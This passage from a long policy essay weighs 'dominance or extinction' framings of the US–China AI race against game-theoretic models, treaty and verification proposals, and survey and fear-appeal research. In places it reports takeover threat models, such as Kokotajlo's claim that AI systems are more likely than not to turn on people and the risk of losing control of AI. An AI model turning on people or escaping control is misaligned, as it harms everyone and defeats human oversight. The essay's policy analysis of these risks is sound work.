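Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted. Mateusz mainly disputes the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose the governments it wanted. It also held a large advantage over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and never used it to strike Moscow. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. Mateusz admits this comparison is loose, partly because industrial countries have little to gain from the island.

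Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue the opposite, but the two men are describing different tasks. In 1991 the coalition only had to destroy an army. After 2003 the United States had a similar advantage but could not turn Iraq into the country it wanted. The 1991 war is relevant to whether a decisive advantage would let the United States disarm a rival, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The later failures seem more relevant to whether it could make American values prevail for good.

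Mateusz asks what the United States would do if it raced and gained an advantage that fell short of decisive. A military strike on China would risk nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack would have to get through defences that China had good reason to strengthen. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare against a weaker target. Meanwhile, China would be catching up. The likely result is another Cold War, with proxy conflicts and more dangerous weapons, and neither government would have achieved what it raced for.

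Mateusz wrote this in early 2025 and relied on doubts about whether AI would soon start to improve itself. Those doubts are harder to sustain now. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible in the work of AI coding agents. But Mateusz also argues that an AI could be capable of taking over or wrecking civilisation without being a dependable tool for any government that wanted to dominate the others, and this point doesn't depend on timing. Someone who believes it can drop "dominance" from the framing and keep "extinction", so that officials hear about the danger without also hearing that winning the race would bring dominance.

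Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both halves of the "dominance or extinction" framing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and people and institutions must reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took around 40 years. On this view, a country benefits from AI by using it widely, and inventing it first gives no decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control powerful systems as they do other hazardous technology, with measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

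Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute an argument about adoption, although AI agents that do the reorganising themselves might. They also doubted that AI would become much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That narrower prediction already looks vulnerable, since Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It could still hold, because changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

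Narayanan and Kapoor are awkward allies for someone who wants to slow an AI race. If AI is a normal technology, as they argue, there is no need to race towards superintelligence or to sign a treaty against it. They favour making societies more resilient, and they warn that attempts to restrict who can build advanced AI would concentrate power. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and expects superintelligence soon, replies that readers who share Lee's view should oppose a slowdown and say so. Naming more outcomes may keep such readers engaged, but they would still have little reason to support a pause.

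### Advocates who name several dangers

Other critics of the binary framing do want a slower race, and they argue for one by naming more of what could go wrong. Rendall and colleagues give three dangers: a rival overtakes you, the race causes a war, or humanity loses control of AI.

Critics of these framings start with a danger that hawks already fear. At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. If Washington's talk of a race persuades Beijing to join one, Washington will have created the competitor it was worried about.

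Their argument about war doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure each other's AI, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win it. One side might also have suffered a secret cyberattack and not know how weak it had become. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers already disagree about its status. Even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to fire.

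Rendall and colleagues also warn that if early attempts to align AGI seem to work, governments may become complacent about losing control of it, as they have about nuclear deterrence because it has not failed yet.

A listener can reject any one of these dangers and still have two reasons to avoid a race. Military planners and other officials who are least likely to be moved by the risk of extinction are among those best placed to judge the argument about war. Rendall and colleagues propose fairly modest measures. They doubt that limits on AI development could hold in the long run, because better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and they put more hope in safety research that countries share with their rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear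 weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with two endings, and later made a much more ambitious demand. In the ending its writers thought more likely, the race continues and everyone dies. In the other, the leading American company stops at a crucial moment and rebuilds its AI on safer lines. Mowshowitz calls this a hail mary pass that turns out well. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the same two endings as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". If informed readers can see the second ending as either a lucky escape or a disaster, an American official could easily see it as a victory.

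Readers also complained that *AI 2027* told nobody what to do. In July 2026 the group answered with a proposal, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announces as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors wanted to work things out step by step, they wrote, "rather than rely on high-level abstractions like doom or utopia". In the proposal, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out how the deal would work:

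1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone temporarily stops training new models while inspectors check that the chips are only running existing ones.
2. After long negotiations training resumes, but companies have to publish their research methods. The models' weights, the numbers that make a trained system work, stay secret so that a covert project cannot copy them.
3. New data centres go up where a rival could easily seize them. In the scenario China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own machines to keep them out of the other's hands.

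From the mid-2030s, the countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. They make AI more capable only when they trust the results.

The proposal describes one future in detail, in which the deal works, and sketches four other policies: sabotaging rivals to buy time, building a lead and spending it on safety, racing, and shutting everything down. These four are choices rather than outcomes, and more than one of them could end in the same catastrophe. The interview with Kokotajlo groups the dangers of racing into five, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as running "from mass job loss to World War III to AIs nobody can control".

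If the race continues without a deal, the authors still expect either human extinction or a dictatorship of the few people who command the first superintelligence. But they have added a third ending that governments can choose. This change is smaller than it looks, but it corrects the weakness that matters most for policy, which is that someone who hears only about dominance and extinction has no outcome to aim for except winning.

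The second bad ending also differs from the dominance that hawks describe, because most Americans lose. No president could easily use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but superintelligence, Kokotajlo argues, would be extremely effective in domestic politics, so Americans have their own reason to want a deal. In a passage that the *Short summary* quotes, the proposal says that Plan A should appeal to anyone worried about loss of control or concentrated power, "except for the people in whom the power would concentrate by default". It also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Advocates of a slowdown need support from elites, including the leaders of these companies, so naming this danger may alienate some of them even if it wins support elsewhere.

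The authors give their own plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

### What a longer list costs

Campaigners who prefer one stark claim can object that a long list dilutes it. A legislator with ten minutes may remember the claim that AI will kill everyone but probably won't remember five dangers in order. Mowshowitz accepts that hardly anyone reads a long plan and that most people reduce it to a few sentences. He expected people to remember five points from the 2040 proposal: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the world's computing power, threaten to destroy it if the deal fails, and expect very fast change anyway.

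None of those five points is a danger. The summary conveyed the recommendation better than the reasons for it. Axios' *First look* did the same, opening its report by saying that the group wanted to "slow everything down". If this is typical, dilution is a smaller problem for a campaign with a clear demand, because people can repeat the demand even after they forget the list. But a demand without its reasons is easy to dismiss, and Mowshowitz thought that such a short version invited misunderstanding.

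A longer list also lets people choose the danger they find easiest to deal with. Axios named four problems that a slowdown could reduce, including massive job loss and loss of control of AI. A senator could read that list, propose a retraining scheme and think she had responded to it. Scott Alexander, who worked on the proposal and wrote *Introducing Plan A* (2026), seems to have expected this. He relays Kokotajlo's hope that people will compare such promises with Plan A and ask whether the politician making them has any idea where AI is heading.

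Lists written for governments often lead to preparation instead of restraint. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report from a European think tank, considers five possible paths for AI, from a plateau to systems that automate their own improvement. It warns policymakers against relying heavily on any one path and offers 20 policies meant to work across them. A government could follow that advice and still do nothing to slow the race. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "grand challenges" including human takeover, drone swarms and the rights of digital beings, and its main advice is also to prepare early.

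Advocates can limit this problem by checking what each danger would justify by itself. War between nuclear powers, or a coup by whoever controls the winning system, is a reason to slow a race even for someone who believes nothing else on the list. Job losses could justify a slowdown, but they could also justify a tax or welfare payments. Slow, ordinary change doesn't justify a slowdown. The three dangers that Rendall and colleagues chose all come from racing, so an official who picks the mildest still has a reason to avoid racing. Leaving out the benign futures makes such a list more persuasive, but an advocate who thinks those futures are likely would be misleading people by using it.

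Naming more outcomes can also mislead. If Soares, who expects extinction, gave it no more space than job losses, his audience would misunderstand what he believes. A speaker can avoid this by ranking the dangers, as Kokotajlo did in his interview when he went through the five problems from least to most worrying. Kokotajlo named more outcomes than Soares usually does but was hardly less alarming, since he also said that AI systems were more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions.

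A detailed scenario can also make a speaker's beliefs unclear. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the proposal before publication, complained that readers could not easily tell which parts the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. He also objected to presenting the future as a race with China. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied that people in Washington already think and talk this way. Mowshowitz has argued against the race framing for years, but he agreed with Larsen that most readers would dismiss a scenario without it.

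Soares called the 2040 proposal the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He thinks people working on alignment with AI's help will probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway. He hopes an attempt at Plan A would produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders shut down superintelligence research entirely.

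## When fear of domination or extinction makes slowing the better choice

Advocates and critics of the binary framing both predict how governments will react to it, but the first and simpler question is what a purely self-interested government should do if it believed the whole warning. That depends on how likely extinction is, how bad defeat would be, and whether the government sees any third outcome.

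### A worked example

Suppose two governments each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each rates the endings on a scale from 0, for human extinction, to 1, for its own lasting dominance. The numbers here are only an illustration, and nobody should read them as estimates. Four quantities matter:

- *r* is the value of living under the rival's dominance. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction sets *r* at 0.
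- *s* is the value of an agreed slowdown, in which neither side dominates. Here it is 0.6.
- *x* is the chance that humanity loses control and dies out if both race.
- *y* is the same chance if only one races.

Two racers are equally likely to win, and a lone racer wins unless it loses control. It makes sense for *x* to be higher than *y*, because a racer with a rival close behind has less time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

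Now suppose the rival is racing. If the government races too, its expected value is (1−*x*)(1+*r*)/2, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of winning and losing. If it holds back, its expected value is (1−*y*)*r*. Racing is therefore the better choice when (1−*x*)(1+*r*)/2 > (1−*y*)*r*.

If *r* is 0, racing is the better choice for every *x* below 1. Even with a 99 percent chance of extinction, racing gives the government a 0.5 percent chance of dominance, while holding back leads to nothing it values. But if *r* is 0.4, *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.5, racing is worth 0.14 and holding back is worth 0.20. The government then does better to hold back even without a treaty, while its rival races. With the same *x* and *y*, holding back is better whenever *r* is above 0.25.

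An agreed slowdown depends on a different comparison. If the rival keeps to the deal, a government gets *s* by also keeping to it and 1−*y* by cheating. With *s* at 0.6, the deal holds when *y* is 0.5, because cheating is worth only 0.5, and breaks when *y* is 0.3, because cheating is then worth 0.7. Neither *r* nor *x* enters this comparison. The table shows what one government can expect in three cases, with *x* at 0.8 throughout.

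| | *r* = 0, *y* = 0.5 | *r* = 0, *y* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.4, *y* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.70 against 0.60) or races (0.10 against 0). Both therefore race and get 0.10, although they would each get 0.60 if both held back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it.

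The first column is a stag hunt, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. The term comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A hunter who doubts his partner goes after a rabbit, which he can catch alone. Each government does best by doing whatever the other does. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

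In the third column, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The only change from the first column is that the government thinks defeat would be bad but survivable. Smaller changes in *r* matter too. When *r* is 0.1, holding back is better if there is at least a three-in-eight chance that the rival is doing the same, and when *r* is 0.2, a one-in-six chance is enough.

### What a warning changes

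A message can help the case for a slowdown by raising *x* and *y*, hurt it by lowering *r*, and fail by leaving out *s*. "Dominance or extinction" can do all three. Convincing a senator that superintelligence would probably kill everyone raises *x* and *y*. If the speaker also describes Chinese dominance as the end of everything Americans value, that pushes *r* towards 0. And if the speaker mentions no other outcome, the senator compares only the bottom two rows of the table and misses the 0.60 in the top row.

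When *x* and *y* are equal, raising both risks together still leaves racing as the better response to a racing rival at every *r* below 1. A country that holds back gives up its chance of winning without making extinction less likely. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" puts both risks close to 1. A country would then gain almost nothing by cheating on a treaty, so the claim is a very strong argument for a treaty. It is a weak argument for stopping alone, although at such odds that choice hardly affects the outcome.

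Fear of defeat can also help hold an agreement together once both sides have joined it and can watch each other, though before that it mostly gives them a reason not to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model in which states regard defeat by a rival as exactly as bad as catastrophe. The paper concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, and that correcting it could make cheating more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low. The worked example shows why. Suppose a government expects its rival to notice any cheating at once and start racing too, and *x* is only 0.1. With *r* at 0, cheating leads to a race worth 0.45, less than the 0.6 from the deal, so the deal holds. With *r* at 0.4, the race is worth 0.63, and the deal breaks.

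### How much risk is enough

In several published models of this choice, an agreement is stable if the risk is high enough, but how high it must be differs between models.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest rule. It counts the present situation as zero and compares how bad extinction would be with how good winning would be. If extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good, an agreement can hold once the risk of extinction passes 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent if extinction is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if the two are equal. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, just as the test above for an agreed slowdown doesn't include *r*.

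In the terms of the worked example, *s* is 0.9, 0.99 and 0.5 in the three cases. The essay's thresholds are therefore low because it treats life without superintelligence as nearly as good as winning. Many people would agree, but a leader who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might not. One reader commented that for an individual decision-maker, building it quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government officials aren't thinking about this, though the heads of AI companies might be.

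*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), compares the risk of catastrophe with the gain from speed. It assumes that a country that accelerates is more likely to build AGI first, and that if either country accelerates, both face the same expected loss from catastrophe. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 units more than finishing second, and a cautious country has a 20 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. If both are cautious, each has a 50 percent chance, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 3 units. If the shared loss is below 3 units, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 3, neither country gains by accelerating alone when both are cautious, but neither gains by slowing alone when both are accelerating.

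The report also considers a longer contest, in which the countries choose again each round and AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI is probably still far off, because each side has more to gain from the rounds in between and more to lose if the other retaliates. Campaigners who say superintelligence is a year or two away may be right, and they give officials a reason to act quickly. But they also imply that there is little time left to punish a country that cheats.

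*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six co-authors, sets a stricter test. Each country either races, with a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows it down. A country that "pauses" keeps building superintelligence, but carefully, and might still get there first. In the model, a safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence.

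For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas make a mutual pause stable when *C* is at least 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A country would pause while its rival races only if *C* reached 8.9. On the scale of the worked example, these thresholds correspond to *r* values of about 0.6 and 0.9. A government that took the binary framing literally and thought foreign rule no better than extinction would race in both cases.

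The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning. If the countries are instead less sure what it would take to build superintelligence, the second threshold falls to about 2.2. The dominance half of the message works against both conditions, because officials hear from it that the winner takes everything and that superintelligence is certainly coming.

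Roussel and colleagues, unlike the LessWrong essay and the RAND report, find conditions under which a country should hold back alone. In their model, the winner's own precautions determine whether humanity keeps control, so a careful country makes the world safer whenever it wins. The other two assume that a single racer creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues conclude that in every game they studied, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. They leave modeling a risk that grows with the number of racers for later work.

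Roussel and colleagues also find that the leader in a race will pause at a lower level of *C* than the follower. In their example, the leader wins 88 percent of the time when both countries choose the same strategy. It will pause at any level of *C* if its rival does, and once *C* reaches about 1.4 it will pause even if its rival races. The follower won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those two values the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome the researchers call "Subversion". An American official who thinks the United States is well ahead might therefore find a pause attractive but still have good reason to doubt that China would join it.

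The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the paper, accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a contest to move first, in which rational states race anyway. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful and finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

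### Changing the game one step at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and revise them as their argument proceeds. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes and don't calculate a threshold.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
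| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. The second row, in which a race looks more dangerous, is still a prisoner's dilemma. A warning about the race as a whole makes both governments unhappier with where they are heading, but each would still rather race alone than hold back together. To change that, an advocate has to lower the value of racing alone or raise the value of cooperation.

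The paper lowers the first by questioning whether the winner would really overpower everyone else, since the leader might need AI many generations ahead of its rivals' to do so. A speaker who promises dominance to the winner cannot use this argument. But raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 5 would by itself turn the first row into a stag hunt, even for someone who still believes in decisive advantage. This is the strongest theoretical reason to mention a third ending.

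The last column stays at 0, so the authors reach a stag hunt without assuming that anyone fears defeat less. They note in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen their case, but they set this aside. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since each government's choice affects the other's.

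### A race in the laboratory

These models describe what calculating governments should do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback rose with the number of times the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending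 on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. A separate test of how much the players liked to gamble did not predict their choices.

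The rival's last move mattered more. In an analysis that accounted for both players' last moves and their positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

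The experiment gives campaigners some reason to doubt that people who already think the risk is high will be more careful if convinced it is even higher, and some reason to think that people might be more careful if they learn that a rival is holding back. It is a poor guide to how people would act under a threat of extinction, because a setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI that kills everyone would also kill those who lost the race. Another limit is that the players were members of the public with only a few pounds at stake.

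### What the models leave out

In a stag hunt each side needs to know what the other is doing, but most of these models cover little of how it would find out. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty on superintelligence, describe verification work as still at an early stage. Until the technology matures, they expect countries would have to accept permanent on-site inspectors or switch off their chips. They also think monitoring will get harder the longer AI advances before an agreement begins. Better data and algorithms could allow AI to advance despite limits on chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check that researchers aren't doing forbidden work, which is much harder to see than a data centre.

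An agreement can also weaken while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a deal like the one in the AI Futures Project's 2040 proposal, in which computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that decided to cheat could reach the frozen frontier faster. In one example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months once it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the follower would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at some point the two countries might no longer be willing to pay for that monitoring.

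Punishment could make up for some of this. In the worked example, a deal that breaks when *y* is 0.3 would hold again if cheating brought a penalty greater than 0.1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and respond to quite small violations, and that few people have proposed ways to do it. The threat of sabotage would also discourage cheating, but they can't say whether it would raise or lower the risk of nuclear escalation.

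Most of the models also assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose the US government thinks *y* is 0.5 and the Chinese government thinks it is 0.3. The US would keep an agreement, but China would break it. If the US knows this, it won't sign, and if it also puts *r* at 0, it will race, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed. A campaign that persuades only one government may therefore achieve little. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows what the other believes.

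Finally, the people who decide for a country have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, and that a choice that helps win an election may be bad for the country in the long run. The value of *s* to a president depends on whether voters would reward a slowdown or call it surrender.

Companies also race each other within the national race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once enough firms are competing, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. The head of such a firm could believe everything the campaigners say about extinction and still keep racing. The paper suggests that mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to bind themselves could help in some circumstances. A government would have to impose or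 support most of these measures, and it is less likely to do so if it is counting on the same firms to beat China.

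## What survey experiments with the public have found

Researchers have tested warnings about AI mostly on the general public, not on the people who would negotiate with Beijing or vote on a bill. Public opinion matters because a president who agreed to a slowdown would have to defend it to voters, but it may not matter much yet. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues voters care little about. In its survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Experiments on voters are therefore better evidence of the pressure decision-makers might face than of how they would react to the same warning.

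### Extinction warnings and everyday harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, a speaker who opens with extinction will find it harder to interest the audience in any other danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

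Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the New York Times. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

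The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction. The third experiment found no such drop. In the first, the same headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm. People who had read about extinction still thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

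People can apparently take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one. This is encouraging for a campaigner who wants to mention extinction alongside war or a coup. It is weaker evidence about the binary framing, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of harm people read about and did not compare a choice between two outcomes with a longer list of outcomes. They also asked participants about petitions and AI policies, but the effects they report in the article are on beliefs about what AI might do. Since the control group read nothing, some of the effect could come from reading any news about AI.

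A few headlines convey little of an argument that fills a book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who heard more of it. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

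Listeners' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The listeners newest to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

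This was not an experiment, since it had no comparison group, and people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may also have given the answer they thought he wanted. The difference between newcomers and experts is still worth testing on officials, because it suggests that a blunt warning might move a legislator who is new to the subject more than an adviser who already knows it well.

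### Persuading people and mobilising them

Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and CFG, and want to build public demand for AI regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

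The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. From thousands of these choices, the researchers could rank all 18 messages and estimate how far apart they were.

Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

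A ranking like this always puts some theme last, even if all of them work. Every group saw a message, so the results can't show whether an extinction warning makes people more likely to act than no message would. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. The winning theme has a problem too, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

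The results fit well enough with those of Hoes and Gilardi if persuasion and mobilisation are treated as separate tests. Mobilising people is harder because it requires them to put time or effort into a belief, not just hold it. Research on vaccination shows the same gap between persuasion and mobilisation. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

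For a slowdown, the two tests matter to different people. A campaign that needs thousands of letters to Congress should take the MaxDiff ranking seriously, though people who write because they fear for their jobs may ask for job protection instead of a treaty. A senator who already believes the warning needs a policy she thinks would work and a way to defend it to her constituents, whether or not she finds a petition compelling.

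### Fear and a remedy that works

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the extinction framing's poor results with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. They suggest that this may lead most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies."

Decades of research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger, give only limited support to that explanation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. The typical person who received it ended up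 more favourable than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The message explicitly mentioned death in 89 of the samples, and they found no support for any of their three predictions from terror management theory, including that mentioning death would weaken a message asking people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem. Trippenbach and colleagues give another reason extinction may have come last in the MaxDiff test, which is that people have no experience of anything like it.

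Who is in danger may matter too. A 1965 study in the collection compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The threat to the family changed attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the intended direction, the threat to the nation had practically no effect, and the threat to the listener backfired. These numbers are very rough because each comparison had no more than 28 people, but they are some reason to test MIRI's phrase "including their children" against warnings about national defeat.

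A frightening message also works better when it comes with reassurance about the remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated two kinds of reassurance across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. One is that the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. The other is that people are able to take the action, for example because getting the vaccine is easy.

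Fear appeals changed intentions and behaviour by 0.35 standard deviations when they told people that the remedy worked, and by 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no measurable difference.

If the same holds for AI, a warning about extinction should build more support for a slowdown when the speaker also explains why a slowdown would work, for example by describing how inspectors could check a rival's data centres. "Dominance or extinction" contains no such explanation, so a listener who fears Chinese dominance may settle on the most familiar remedy, building faster. This worry is more specific than the general complaint that talk of doom puts people off, but no experiment has tested it.

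The analogy with health has limits. Four-fifths of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected were about health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. In the 11 comparisons on environmental or social problems, the average effect was only 0.06. One possible reason is that a person can act alone to get a vaccine but not to stop climate change. For a voter, an AI treaty looks more like climate change. A legislator is somewhere in between, since she can vote for a treaty but can't make China keep it.

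### Attitudes to cooperation with China

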